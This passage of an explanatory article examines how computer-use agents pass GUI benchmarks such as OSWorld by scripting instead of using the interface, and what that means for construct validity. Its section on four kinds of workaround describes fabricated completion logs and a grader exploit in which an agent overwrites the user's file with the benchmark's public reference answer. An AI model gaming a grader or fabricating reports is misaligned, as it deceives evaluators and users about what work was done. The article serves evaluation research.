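# When AI agents pass GUI benchmarks without using the GUI: workarounds and the validity of test scores

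## How GUI benchmarks run and score a task

A GUI benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring how well an AI model operates a graphical user interface (GUI), meaning the windows, menus and buttons that a person sees on a screen and controls with a mouse and keyboard. The systems tested are called computer-use agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on a computer over many steps. Most of the tasks are small and ordinary, such as deleting a shop's cookies from a browser or duplicating two slides. The agent works on a real desktop inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the tester can reset. When the agent stops, a script checks the machine's state and assigns a score.

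The best-known benchmark of this kind is OSWorld, which has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *OSWorld*). Of these, 268 involve a single application and 101 involve several. The applications include the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office programs, the Thunderbird mail client and the image editor GIMP. Most of the tasks come from forums, tutorials and how-to sites. Eight tasks depend on Google Drive and often fail to start properly. Testers may leave these out, according to the project's website (XLANG Lab, *OSWorld*), so many published scores are based on 361 tasks.

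An OSWorld score is a less reliable measure of the share of everyday GUI work an agent can do than people tend to assume. The grading script usually has no record of how the agent reached its result, so an agent that edits a file with a few lines of code can pass just as well as one that clicks through the menus. In a review of the benchmark, the research institute Epoch AI judged that almost half the tasks need little or no GUI use.

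### What the agent sees and does

At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action. The most natural observation is a screenshot of the whole desktop. OSWorld also supplies an accessibility tree, a structured text description of the elements on the screen. The raw tree can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), so Xie and colleagues cut it down to each element's type, name, text, position and size. An agent with only the tree needs no vision, because it can read that a button named "Save" is at certain coordinates and click there.

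The actions cover what a person can do with a mouse and keyboard: moving, clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing and pressing key combinations. Three special actions let the agent wait, declare the task finished or declare it impossible. The agent writes ordinary actions as Python code for pyautogui, a library that simulates mouse and keyboard input. For example, `click(300, 540)` clicks at that point on the screen. The agent can also put these commands in a loop.

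An agent that can press keys can also use the command-line interface (CLI). On Ubuntu, Ctrl+Alt+T opens a terminal, a window for typed commands, from which the agent can start any script the machine will run. Some test set-ups give the agent a separate tool for running code, so it doesn't need to open a terminal.

A harness is the software that shows the model the environment, gives it tools and passes on its actions. Promptfoo's guide *Evaluate OSWorld with Inspect* explains how to run the OSWorld benchmark through Inspect, an evaluation framework that provides the Ubuntu desktop, the screenshots, the tool for controlling the computer, the loop that repeatedly calls the model, and the scorer. The version of Inspect in the guide supports only 246 of OSWorld's 369 tasks.

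A harness also comes with a standing prompt. The prompt in one packaged copy of OSWorld on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, gives the agent 200 steps and full authority to act without asking permission. It advises the agent to stay on a website that is already open, and it contains no rule against terminals or scripts.

### One task from start to finish

Each OSWorld task is a small structured file. According to the OSWorld documentation, its main parts are an instruction in plain English, a configuration that sets up the machine, and an evaluator that defines success.

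In one spreadsheet task in the Hugging Face copy, for example, the user wants a new sheet called "Sheet2", with cells A1:C1 merged and the words "Demographic Profile" in bold white on blue. The user also wants three pivot tables (summary tables) below that, for sex, civil status and education, with a blank line between them. Before the agent starts, the harness downloads a workbook into the virtual machine and opens it in LibreOffice Calc, a free spreadsheet program.

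After the agent stops, the harness brings the Calc window to the front and presses Ctrl+S to save any unsaved work. It then copies the workbook out of the virtual machine, fetches a reference workbook with the correct answer, and passes both to a function named `compare_table`. This function is the final-state checker, a script that grades a task by inspecting files, settings or application state after the agent stops. For this task, it checks that the pivot tables match the reference in their fields and filters, and that cell A1 has the right text, colours and bold type. It doesn't check the merged cells or the blank lines between the tables, so an agent could apparently skip both and still pass.

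Xie and colleagues define a reward between 0 and 1, which the harness computes at the final step. In practice, it is a function *R*(*s*, *a*) of the machine's final state *s* and the agent's last action *a*. The last action matters because 30 of the 369 tasks are impossible by design, and the agent passes those by declaring failure. An agent that immediately declared failure on every task would therefore score about 8%. The formula does not include the earlier steps, so two runs that end in the same state and both end with "done" receive the same score.

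### One spreadsheet, two routes

One example task in Epoch AI's review is to "Fill all the blank cells in B1:E30" with the value directly above each one. The range covers 120 cells.

An agent working through the GUI first has to find the empty cells in the screenshot. It can then copy the value above each one and paste it down. The tutorial *How to Fill Empty Cells with Value from Above or Below* (2023) describes a quicker method, which uses the option to skip empty cells in Calc's Paste Special command. The agent can fill a spare block of cells with formulas that repeat the cell above, then paste the original block on top with that option switched on. The original values replace the formulas except where the original cells were empty. The agent then copies the result back as plain values. All this takes some skill with the interface, because the agent has to find the right menu, tick the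 right box, drag a selection to exactly row 30, and notice if a paste has landed one column off.

The other route is a short script. With an invented file name, it might look like this:

```python
from openpyxl import load_workbook

path = "/home/user/table.xlsx"
book = load_workbook(path)
sheet = book.active
for row in range(2, 31):
    for col in range(2, 6):          # columns B to E
        if sheet.cell(row, col).value is None:
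            sheet.cell(row, col).value = sheet.cell(row - 1, col).value
book.save(path)
```

The loop runs from top to bottom, so several blanks in a row all take the last value above them. As Epoch AI points out, the agent still has to find out which file the user means, because the instruction does not name it. After that, it hardly needs the screen. However, Calc still has the old version open. If the harness presses Ctrl+S in that window, as it does in the pivot-table task, the old version could overwrite the new one. To prevent this, a careful agent reloads the file in Calc before it finishes.

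Either way, the workbook ends up with the same values in the same 120 cells. A checker like `compare_table` receives only two workbooks and a list of rules, so it cannot distinguish a run with sixty mouse clicks from a run with one script. Epoch AI confirms that OSWorld would not penalise the script.

### Why designers check the final state

A benchmark could instead record a person doing the task and compare the agent's actions with the recording. Several earlier benchmarks used recorded demonstrations, but Xie and colleagues rightly object that this approach assumes each task has one solution and wrongly penalises any others. In the blank-cells task, copying by mouse, copying by keyboard shortcut and pasting with formulas are all correct, yet they share almost no actions. Even two people who use the same menu will click on different pixels.

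Checking the outcome avoids that problem, but the designer must foresee every acceptable outcome, which turned out to be hard. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how the group that maintains OSWorld worked through some 300 reported problems. The instruction for joining two data files didn't specify what to do with the second header row. When told to double-space two paragraphs, an agent might or might not also change the empty line between them. The checker had marked some spreadsheet formulas wrong although they were equivalent to the expected ones. "Fill all blank cells" was also ambiguous, because it could mean every empty cell or only a certain range; naming B1:E30 settles that. In many cases the maintainers kept the instruction and accepted more answers.

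Errors of this sort persist across the field. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of the runs the evaluator had rejected a success, and in 4.7% the task was broken. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't estimate how many passes are undeserved, but undeserved passes also occur. Epoch AI describes an OSWorld task in which the user wants to zoom out "a little bit" from a spreadsheet shown at 260%. The checker only tests whether the zoom level went down, so an unreadable 10% passes.

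A final state also gives developers little help in improving an agent. Dong (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, notes that an agent that makes typing errors needs a different remedy from one that misses its clicks. Both may be recorded only as failures.

### Four kinds of workaround

A benchmark's target skill is the ability it is meant to measure, which here is operating a GUI. A workaround is any way of passing a task without using that skill. Some workarounds are much more worrying than others, and the spreadsheet task can illustrate each kind.

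A *permitted alternative route* achieves the requested outcome and breaks no stated rule. The script above is an example because the user wanted the cells filled, and the script filled them.

A *forbidden bypass* achieves the outcome by a route that the task or the rules exclude. The same script would be a forbidden bypass if the instruction also required the agent to use only Calc's menus. XLANG Lab has put similar restrictions into some OSWorld instructions, such as "using only built-in features".

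*Fabrication* means producing false evidence of a finished task. For example, an agent might leave the cells blank and write a log listing values it never entered. A checker that opens the workbook will find the blank cells, but a grader that relies on the log will miss them.

In a *grader exploit*, an agent gets a pass from the scoring system without doing the task. For example, it could download the reference workbook and save it over the user's file, since the virtual machines have internet access and the reference files are public. For the pivot-table task, the reference is in the same online folder as the starting workbook. Epoch AI raised this possibility but knew of no case in which a model had done it.

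The wider term *reward hacking* means pursuing the score instead of the intended task. It covers fabrication and grader exploits, and many authors also apply it to forbidden bypasses. It is a poor fit for the permitted script, because the user gets exactly what they asked for and the only problem is what people might infer about GUI skill from the score.

### OSWorld's scores since 2024

In the original experiments, the best agent completed 12.24% of the tasks and people completed 72.36%. The people were computer science students with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks or the programs before, and their median time was just under two minutes per task. Their score fairly represents a competent newcomer's first attempt rather than an upper limit on performance.

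The 12.24% score came from GPT-4 working from the accessibility tree, without screenshots. The best agent that had only screenshots reached 5.80%. GPT-4 also scored 20.83% on operating-system tasks, where typed commands are often enough, but only 3.58% on office tasks. So even the benchmark's starting score partly measured something other than the ability to use a screen.

By the release of OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of July 2025, the best score was 60.76%. XLANG Lab runs agents itself for the verified results, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces them, including whether each system had "coding actions", a channel for running code in addition to the mouse and keyboard. Some of the leading results since then are these:

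| Date | System | Coding actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | Yes | 69.9% |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | Yes | 72.6% |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | No | 80.4% |
| May 2026 | Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 83.6% |
| July 2026 | Intelligence Indeed Agent | Yes | 90.2% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | No | 86.0% |

The 90.2% was the highest verified score as of August 7, 2026. Agents with coding actions passed the human figure in December 2025, and agents without them did so in April 2026.

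The test changed as scores rose from 12% to 90%. The 2024 agents had 15 steps per task and the systems in the table had 100. A higher limit can raise scores considerably, as it did for OpenAI's o3 model, which scored 9.1% with 15 steps and 23.0% with 100. The tasks also changed. Epoch AI found that the maintainers had rewritten about another 10% of the instructions after the July 2025 overhaul, and that about 10% of the tasks still had serious errors. Unless later repairs have fixed those errors, 90% is probably close to the highest score a flawless agent could expect. XLANG Lab released a successor, OSWorld 2.0, in June 2026.

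The two systems differ in more than their access to code, so the 4.2-point gap between them can't be attributed to code alone. The 86.0% may also include work done through code, because "no coding actions" only means that the agent had no separate channel for running it. The agent could still use the keyboard to run code in a terminal. Epoch AI saw models without any code tool download packages for editing spreadsheets. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 installed openpyxl, the library in the script above.

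## Measuring a skill and measuring an outcome

An agent that fills the user's blank cells with a script shows that it can complete this kind of task, but it reveals very little about whether it can operate a GUI, because it hardly used one. People cite OSWorld scores as evidence of both abilities, often without separating them, even though a score can be good evidence that an agent completes tasks without being good evidence that it can operate a GUI.

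The distinction is familiar outside computing. Diners judge a cook by the meal, and few mind if a machine chopped the onions. But a cookery school testing knife skills does mind, because it can't learn much about those skills from the finished meal.

Psychologists and educational testers have argued about this problem since the 1950s, and most of their ideas apply to AI benchmarks with little change.

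### Construct validity

A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety, mathematical ability or skill with a GUI, that testers have to infer from performance because they cannot observe it directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of that attribute. The classic statement of the idea is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

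People give tests for different reasons. An employer may ask applicants to manipulate blocks to predict how well they will do the job, and a correlation between test scores and job performance shows whether the test does that. In a work sample, the behaviour on the test may be exactly what the tester wants. Construct validity matters when the tester wants to know about a quality behind the behaviour and cannot measure it directly. The tester then has to find out what accounts for the differences in people's scores.

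An OSWorld task can serve as a work sample or as a sign of a skill. If an agent fills in a spreadsheet by running a script, the pass counts in full as a work sample because the user gets what they asked for. But it is not evidence of GUI skill, because the script did work that normally requires that skill.

Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching people take a test as one of the best informal ways to find out what it measures. They cited a study of the Navy Relative Movement Test, an aptitude test that drew on both spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. Two candidates could presumably reach the same score with quite different strengths. OSWorld also draws on two abilities, operating programs and writing scripts, but its checkers examine only the final state, so we can't tell from a score how much an agent relied on each.

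Coaching raises a similar problem. A test still works as a measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the score, but it is a poor measure if coaching improves only the score. Suppose a developer trains an agent to write a script wherever it can, and its score rises. The higher score fairly reflects outcomes, because users with scriptable tasks get more done. But it is misleading as a measure of GUI skill, because the agent may be no better with a mouse than before.

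The psychologist Samuel Messick described two ways in which a score can misrepresent a construct. *Construct-irrelevant variance* is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct, as when a mathematics test penalises weak readers. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the test misses important parts of the construct, as when an anxiety test covers physical reactions but not emotions. If the construct is GUI skill, a scripted pass can cause both problems, because scripting ability raises the score and the task no longer tests use of the menus and dialogs that its designer may have had in mind. If the construct is completing desktop tasks, scripting ability is a relevant part of it.

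So it makes little sense to ask whether OSWorld is valid without saying what for. Michael Kane, another theorist of testing, argued that testers validate an interpretation of a score rather than the test itself. AERA, APA and NCME's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), the joint guidelines of three American associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement, follows the same principle. In one of its examples, a school district screens children for kindergarten. If low scorers do worse on kindergarten tasks, the score is a valid sign of readiness. But those children might also gain the most from attending, so the district needs separate evidence to claim that keeping them out is best for them.

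Kane broke the interpretation of a test score into a chain of inferences, which makes it easier to see which one a scripted pass undermines. The tester infers a score from a performance, then performance on similar tasks, and then performance in other settings. In the blank-cells task, the score is sound because the cells are correctly filled. It is also reasonable to expect the agent to fill other spreadsheets on similar machines. The last inference fails when the new setting is a program that the agent can reach only through the screen.

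AERA, APA and NCME hold that a user who interprets a test score differently from the test's developer must supply evidence for the new interpretation. A forecaster who cites an OSWorld score as a measure of GUI skill should therefore be able to show that the agent used the GUI, or that how it completed the tasks made no difference.

### A causal test of validity

Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden proposed a simpler and stricter account in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores.

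One way to test whether a pass reflects GUI skill is to ask whether the agent would still have passed if it had been worse at operating a GUI. An agent that clicked through the menus might well have failed, but one that ran a script would still have passed, so GUI skill did not cause its result. The same task can therefore measure GUI skill in one agent but not in another.

The causal account also explains why a correlation with other GUI tests would not settle whether OSWorld measures GUI skill. Cronbach and Meehl relied on a network of expected relationships, including correlations between tests of the same construct. But newer and larger models tend to improve at many things at once, so their scripting and GUI skills could rise together. OSWorld scores would then correlate with a pure GUI test even if every OSWorld pass came from a script. The correlation could disappear if someone trained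 a model heavily on one of the two skills.

The requirement that the attribute exist is not trivial, because "operating a GUI" covers several skills: reading the screen, choosing a plan, hitting the right control and noticing whether anything happened. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues attributed 39.3% of the 122 genuine failures in their audit to poor checking and feedback, 35.2% to planning, and only 13.9% to execution, which includes clicking the wrong place. The most common single fault was repeating an action that had no effect on the screen. An agent that writes a successful script has still understood the request and made a workable plan, so its pass is some evidence that it can plan, but no evidence that it can find a small icon or notice that a dialog failed to open.

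### Reading a test aloud

Schools face a version of this problem when they change test conditions for pupils with disabilities, for example by reading the questions aloud to a pupil who has trouble reading.

In *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, Lovett (2025) distinguishes target skills, which the test is meant to measure, from access skills, which a person needs to take the test. In a psychometrics exam, calculating a confidence interval is a target skill, while filling in circles with a pencil is an access skill. A change in test conditions should help with access skills without affecting target skills. AERA, APA and NCME call a change an *accommodation* if it keeps scores comparable, and a *modification* if it alters what the test measures.

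The same help can be appropriate in one test and invalidate another. In a mathematics test, reading the question is an access skill, and Schneider, Gong and Egan (2021) find in *Testing Accommodations for Students with Dyslexia* that research generally supports reading such tests aloud. In a test of decoding, the skill of turning printed letters into words, someone who reads the words aloud does the task for the pupil. The score may still reflect how well the pupil understands spoken language, but it does not measure decoding.

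The same distinction applies to giving an agent a code tool to run scripts. The tool is a reasonable accommodation if the claim is that the agent gets office work done, because operating the interface is then an access skill. If the claim is that the agent can operate a GUI, doing so is the target skill and the tool is a modification. An accessibility tree is an even closer parallel because it gives the agent the buttons as text, much as the pupil gets the words as speech.

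Test designers sometimes have not decided what skill to measure. Schneider and colleagues point out that by about the third grade, large reading tests mostly measure how well pupils analyse a text. Most testers have come to treat reading aloud on reading tests as a modification, but some disagree. A report by the US National Academies notes that the framework for the reading test in NAEP, a national survey of American pupils, nowhere explicitly includes decoding or fluency in the targeted skill. Unless the designers decide whether these are included, nobody can tell whether reading the test aloud would invalidate the score. "Computer use" is just as ambiguous if a benchmark's designers do not specify whether using the interface is part of the skill.

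A common experimental check is whether a change to a test helps only the people who need it. In a study that Education Week (2010) reported, reading aloud seemed potentially valid for younger pupils, but it raised the scores of 7th graders both with and without disabilities. A 2014 meta-analysis that Schneider and colleagues cite also found gains in both groups, with an effect almost twice as large for pupils with disabilities. When a change helps both groups, Lovett recommends that testers reconsider whether it affects the target skill, or else offer it to everyone. Giving every agent a code tool would make the comparison fairer, but the score still would not measure GUI skill.

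Lovett also warns that an accommodated score may not predict performance in settings where the accommodation is missing. Similarly, a score that an agent earned with scripts may not predict its performance on a machine that does not allow them.

### Splitting a score by route

A little arithmetic shows how much a score can hide. Assign each task an agent attempts to one route, such as the GUI or a script, with a further category for mixtures if necessary. The agent's score is then

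*S* = Σ *w*(*r*) × *p*(*r*)

where the sum runs over the routes *r*, *w*(*r*) is the share of tasks the agent attempts by that route, and *p*(*r*) is its pass rate on those tasks. The shares add up to 1. The formula is just a weighted average, and it holds exactly for any benchmark that counts passes.

In a hypothetical comparison, Agent A uses the GUI for everything, while Agent B writes a script whenever it sees a way to.

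| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks attempted by GUI | 100% | 55% |
| Pass rate on those tasks | 70% | 49.5% |
| Share of tasks attempted by script | 0% | 45% |
| Pass rate on those tasks | – | 95% |
| Score | 70.0% | 70.0% |

For agent B, the sum is 0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.495 = 0.4275 + 0.2723, or about 0.70. Scripts produce 61% of its passes. The agents would tie on a leaderboard, and a customer whose machines allow scripts might reasonably have no preference. If the customer's main program has no scripting interface, they should want to know much more before choosing B.

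B's 49.5% success rate through the GUI can't be directly compared with A's 70% as a measure of GUI skill, because the rates come from different sets of tasks. B chose which tasks to script, and the ones it left for the GUI may be unusually hard. Nobody knows how B would have done by GUI on the other 45%. Its GUI-only score could be anywhere from about 27%, if it had failed all of them, to about 72%, slightly better than A's, if it had passed all of them. To narrow that range, a tester has to make B do the scripted tasks through the GUI.

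With only two routes, the formula can also take this form:

*S* = *g* + *w* × (*c* − *g*)

Here *g* is the pass rate by GUI, *c* the pass rate by script and *w* the share of tasks scripted. A score can therefore rise because the agent gets better at the GUI, because it gets better at scripts, or because it uses scripts more often. Suppose an earlier version of agent B scripted only 10% of tasks, with the same pass rates. It would have scored 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.495, or about 54%. The move from 54% to 70% looks like substantial progress in computer use, yet the pass rate by GUI hasn't changed. (The example assumes that the rates stay constant as tasks move from one route to the other, which would rarely be exactly true.)

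The formula also quantifies Borsboom's causal requirement. If agent A raises its GUI pass rate by 10 points, its score rises by 10 points. The same improvement raises agent B's score by only 5.5 points, because GUI skill affects only 55% of its tasks. If an agent scripted every task, losing all its GUI skill would not change its score.

### The argument for measuring outcomes

Most people who give an agent a spreadsheet want the spreadsheet finished. They would be pleased if a human assistant filled 120 cells with a formula instead of clicking on each one, because choosing an efficient tool is part of being good at office work. It would be odd to mark an agent down for doing the same. A benchmark that forbids scripts the agent would have in real use handicaps it artificially, and may rank an agent that clicks slowly and carefully above a more useful one.

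Established testing practice supports this. AERA, APA and NCME recommend studying how people arrive at their answers when the interpretation of test scores depends on it. A test of mathematical reasoning, for example, should not reward people for following a memorised procedure that works only on that test's questions. But the three organisations also recognise that some problems can be solved in several ways, and that the tester may care only whether the solution is correct.

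Consistent with this view, Dong, Ma and colleagues propose that a checker should test exactly what the task statement declares. If the instruction leaves the method open, the checker should accept every method. If the instruction requires a particular tool, a checker that looks only at the result would give credit for a capability outside the task's stated scope. By this rule, most scripted passes on OSWorld are correct verdicts, because most instructions specify a result but not a method. The rule is sensible, but it concerns whether the agent followed the instruction, so a benchmark can follow it perfectly and still be a poor measure of GUI skill.

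Outcome scores also depend on the test machine. Scripts do well on OSWorld partly because its machines have a terminal and internet access, and many of its programs store their work in files that free software libraries can edit. A locked-down office laptop may have none of these advantages. Dong, Ma and colleagues similarly say that the software around a model matters, since the same model can look competent with one set of tools and incapable with another. A careful outcome claim would be that the agent can complete these tasks on this kind of machine with these permissions.

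The checker must also cover everything the user cares about. A script might fill in the right values but drop a chart from the workbook when it saves the file. If the checker reads only the cells, it will count the damaged file as a success. This is an error in measuring the outcome, so it matters even to someone with no interest in GUI skill.

### The argument for measuring the skill

Some software has no practical interface other than its GUI. An agent may have to use an old accounting program through a remote desktop, where it receives only a picture of the screen and can send back only clicks and keystrokes. A script on the agent's own machine cannot edit records inside that program. In such cases, a benchmark that restricts the agent to the GUI reproduces a real workplace constraint. It is also fair for a test of GUI skill to block workarounds, even if an agent would otherwise prefer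 them.

A measure of the skill is also more useful for prediction. Cronbach and Meehl observed that test users often have to predict behaviour in situations where no one has data, so they need to rely on fairly general constructs. If GUI skill is reasonably general, a good measure of it should help predict how an agent will handle a program that no benchmark includes. The share of spreadsheets an agent can fill by script will not help much.

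Part of a rising score may come from agents completing more of their tasks with scripts, and that source of growth ends once they have scripted every task that allows it. A forecaster who extends the trend line without knowing how agents completed the tasks could expect steady improvement in GUI skill when there has been little, and the forecast could turn out too high or too low.

Safety judgments need both kinds of measurement. The outcome matters most when judging whether an agent could cause some harm on a machine it already controls, and a tester who banned scripts would underestimate the danger. But suppose a bank protects payments by letting staff approve them only through a particular program's windows. To judge how much protection that gives against an agent, the bank needs to know how well the agent operates unfamiliar windows, which Agent B's 70% does not measure.

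The two sides disagree less than they appear to, since most of their arguments concern different uses of a score. The outcome view is right for a customer whose machines resemble the benchmark's. It is much less convincing when people use the score to predict what an agent will do on different machines, as they often do with headline results.

### Construct validity in AI benchmarks

AI tests often have poor evidence of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of the subject so far. It began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts then checked these by hand and reviewed 445 benchmarks, answering 21 questions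 about each.

Nearly every article had a weakness. Although 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, almost half of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. In 81.3% of the benchmarks, at least part of the score depended on whether the model's answer exactly matched a reference answer. Like OSWorld's checkers, exact matching ignores how the model reached its result.

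These figures describe what authors reported, so they don't show what share of benchmarks are invalid. Two reviewers who independently reviewed the same 46 articles agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference.

The most relevant of Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations is to measure the phenomenon "and only the phenomenon". Their example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems intended to test reasoning. A model can reason correctly and still make an arithmetic slip. The benchmark's creators gave their own model a calculator, in effect a test accommodation that removes arithmetic as an obstacle and leaves the reasoning to the model. Other testers might not provide one, and their scores would then differ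 for reasons unrelated to reasoning. Bean and colleagues would build the help into the benchmark, for example by letting the model answer with a formula that the scorer evaluates. A code tool on OSWorld causes the same problem when only some testers supply it, and it may also replace the skill being tested.

They also recommend defining a phenomenon partly by what it excludes. For instance, repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. A GUI benchmark could likewise state that editing a file from a script is not operating a GUI. Their recommendation to analyse the errors models make is less helpful here, because a successful workaround is recorded as a pass. To find workarounds, testers have to examine the passes too.

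The review counts good and bad practices but does not estimate how valid any particular benchmark is. Cronbach and Meehl had earlier considered how to estimate validity as the proportion of variation in scores that comes from the construct. Suppose a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition is not part of creativity. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16% of the variation is irrelevant. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a better measure of creativity, then tentatively at least 36% is relevant, which puts the relevant share between 36% and 84%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) addresses the same problem for language models.

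Any such estimate for a GUI benchmark would depend on which agents were tested. If every agent scripted the same 45% of tasks and passed 95% of them, scripts would add about 43 points to every score and account for none of the differences between agents. The ranking would reflect GUI skill on the remaining tasks, though a high score could still come mostly from scripts. When some agents script heavily and others hardly at all, as with A and B, the ranking becomes unreliable too.

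## How much of an OSWorld score requires the GUI

The hypothetical agent B scripted 45% of its tasks, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the share of OSWorld tasks that need little or no GUI use. An agent may still click through tasks it could have scripted, so the estimate doesn't measure how often agents avoid the GUI. In a later experiment, a model that never saw the screen did about as well on the benchmark as the same model working from screenshots.

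### Epoch AI's task-by-task review

One of the review's two authors inspected all 361 tasks to judge whether an agent could complete each one from a terminal alone, whether terminal commands and Python scripts could reduce the GUI work that seemed intended, and whether the task contained a serious error. The other author gave a second opinion on a random sample, and most of the published percentages count only classifications both authors agreed on.

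About 15% of the tasks, or some 54, need only a terminal. Some of these never tested GUI skill in the first place. In one, a word processor has frozen and the user asks for help to force it to quit "from the command line". Others are less clear. One user wants to install an extension in the code editor VS Code from a file on the machine. A person would probably open the extensions panel, find the right menu entry and pick the file in a dialog, but one typed command does the same job:

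`code --install-extension /home/user/test.vsix`

The instruction doesn't mention a method, so the command is a permitted alternative route.

In another 30% of tasks, or about 108, the intended workflow uses the GUI, but scripts can replace much of it. Spreadsheet tasks are the clearest examples, because Python has good packages for editing workbooks. These tasks usually still need a little interaction with the desktop, as the blank-cells task does.

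Epoch AI also saw agents take these routes. Models with a code tool often used packages such as openpyxl, and so did some models without one. In the Claude Sonnet 4 run mentioned earlier, the task was to collect contact details from documents into an Excel table. The reviewers did not count how often this happened, so their 45% doesn't measure how much any particular agent scripted.

The labels also rest on the judgement of two people who inspected the tasks, and a strong agent may find a scripted route that neither of them thought of.

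### What else affects the score

Even on the other 55% of tasks, a pass often depends on guessing what the user means as well as on skill with the GUI. One instruction is to align the first textbox on each of three slides to the right, centre and left respectively. That could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides, several boxes form a group, so "the first textbox" could also mean either the whole group or only the top box. One of Epoch AI's authors considered the task fatally ambiguous, while the other thought the best guess was to align the text in the top box, which is what the checker tests for.

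The reviewers suggest that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks, because people passed 72% in the original experiments. But people can pass an ambiguous task by guessing correctly, so the 28% limits only the share of tasks that people failed because of ambiguity. The maintainers have also rewritten many instructions since those experiments.

The serious errors in roughly 10% of tasks distort scores in both directions. One task requires the agent to calculate a price from a table. The reference answer is 24.93, but the reviewers calculated 25.27, so an agent that answers correctly fails. In another, the user requests rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but the checker also requires a pick-up and return time of noon, which the user never mentioned. Other checkers are too lax, like the one that accepts any reduction in zoom, and pass agents that haven't done the task correctly.

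About another 10% of the tasks rely on live websites. The checker for one hotel search looks for elements at exact positions in a TripAdvisor page's structure, so a redesign could make the task impossible to pass.

The repairs also make scores harder to compare over time. Epoch AI says the July 2025 overhaul changed most of the instructions, whereas XLANG Lab says it mainly changed the checkers and left instructions alone where it could. Either way, a model could score higher after the overhaul without having improved, because correct work that used to fail now passes.

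Scores also depend on the harness, so a ten-point difference between two leaderboard entries may have nothing to do with the models. Yutori's copy of the verified results includes four agents built on Claude Opus 4.5, each with a limit of 100 steps and a single attempt per task. They scored 66.0%, 67.1%, 74.5% and 76.3%. All but the 67.1% agent had a separate channel for running code, so such a channel doesn't guarantee a higher score.

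### What a total score reveals about GUI tasks

Although a total score can't show how an agent did on the tasks that need the GUI, it does limit the possibilities. Let *w* now be the share of tasks on which an agent could bypass the GUI, whether or not it did so. Let *b* be its pass rate on those tasks and *h* its pass rate on the rest. The total score is

*S* = *w* × *b* + (1 − *w*) × *h*

which rearranges to

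*h* = (*S* − *w* × *b*) / (1 − *w*)

A leaderboard gives *S* but not *b*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the agent passed every task it could bypass, *b* is 1 and *h* is as low as it can be. If it failed all of them, *b* is 0 and *h* is as high as it can be. Since *h* must itself lie between 0 and 1,

max(0, (*S* − *w*) / (1 − *w*)) ≤ *h* ≤ min(1, *S* / (1 − *w*))

For a score of 70% and *w* = 0.45, the lower limit is 0.25 / 0.55, or about 45%. The upper limit works out to 127%, so it is capped at 100%. An agent that scores 70% may therefore have failed more than half of the tasks that need the GUI, or passed them all.

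The table shows the formula's results for several scores. In the middle column, only the terminal-only tasks count as ones the agent could complete without the GUI. The last column also includes the partly scriptable tasks.

| Total score | Range for the rest, *w* = 0.15 | Range for the rest, *w* = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.2% (best agent, 2024) | 0–14% | 0–22% |
| 60.8% (best agent, July 2025) | 54–71% | 29–100% |
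| 70.0% | 65–82% | 45–100% |
| 86.0% (Claude Fable 5, August 2026) | 84–100% | 75–100% |
| 90.2% (Intelligence Indeed Agent, July 2026) | 88–100% | 82–100% |

High scores are more informative about GUI ability because they leave fewer failures that could have been on GUI tasks. Claude Fable 5 failed 14% of the tasks. Even if all of those failures were among the 55% of tasks that need the GUI, it would have failed only about a quarter of that group. By these labels, scripts alone can't explain the best recent scores. But the ranges of possible GUI success rates are still wide enough that an agent scoring 86.0% overall could be better at the GUI tasks than one scoring 90.2%.

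Given Epoch AI's labels, *w* = 0.45 is a worst case, because it means counting partly scriptable tasks as needing no GUI skill and ignoring whatever the agent did by mouse on tasks it could have scripted. The bottom of each range also assumes that the agent passed every task on which it could bypass the GUI. If an agent with a total score of 86.0% failed a tenth of those tasks, its pass rate on the rest would be about 83%, above the 75% in the table.

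Xie and colleagues publish the trajectories of all verified runs, which record what the agents saw and did. With the trajectories and a label for each task, anyone could calculate *h* directly instead of relying on these limits, and could also check which route each agent took.

### The same model with and without the screen

*WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of tasks requiring both the GUI and code, and also reports a direct test on OSWorld. GPT-5.5 attempted the same tasks in the same environment with two sets of tools. The CLI agent used a terminal and code, with no screenshots, while the vision agent had screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The prompts differed only in how they described the tools. The test left out eight tasks that need account credentials, which many other testers also omit.

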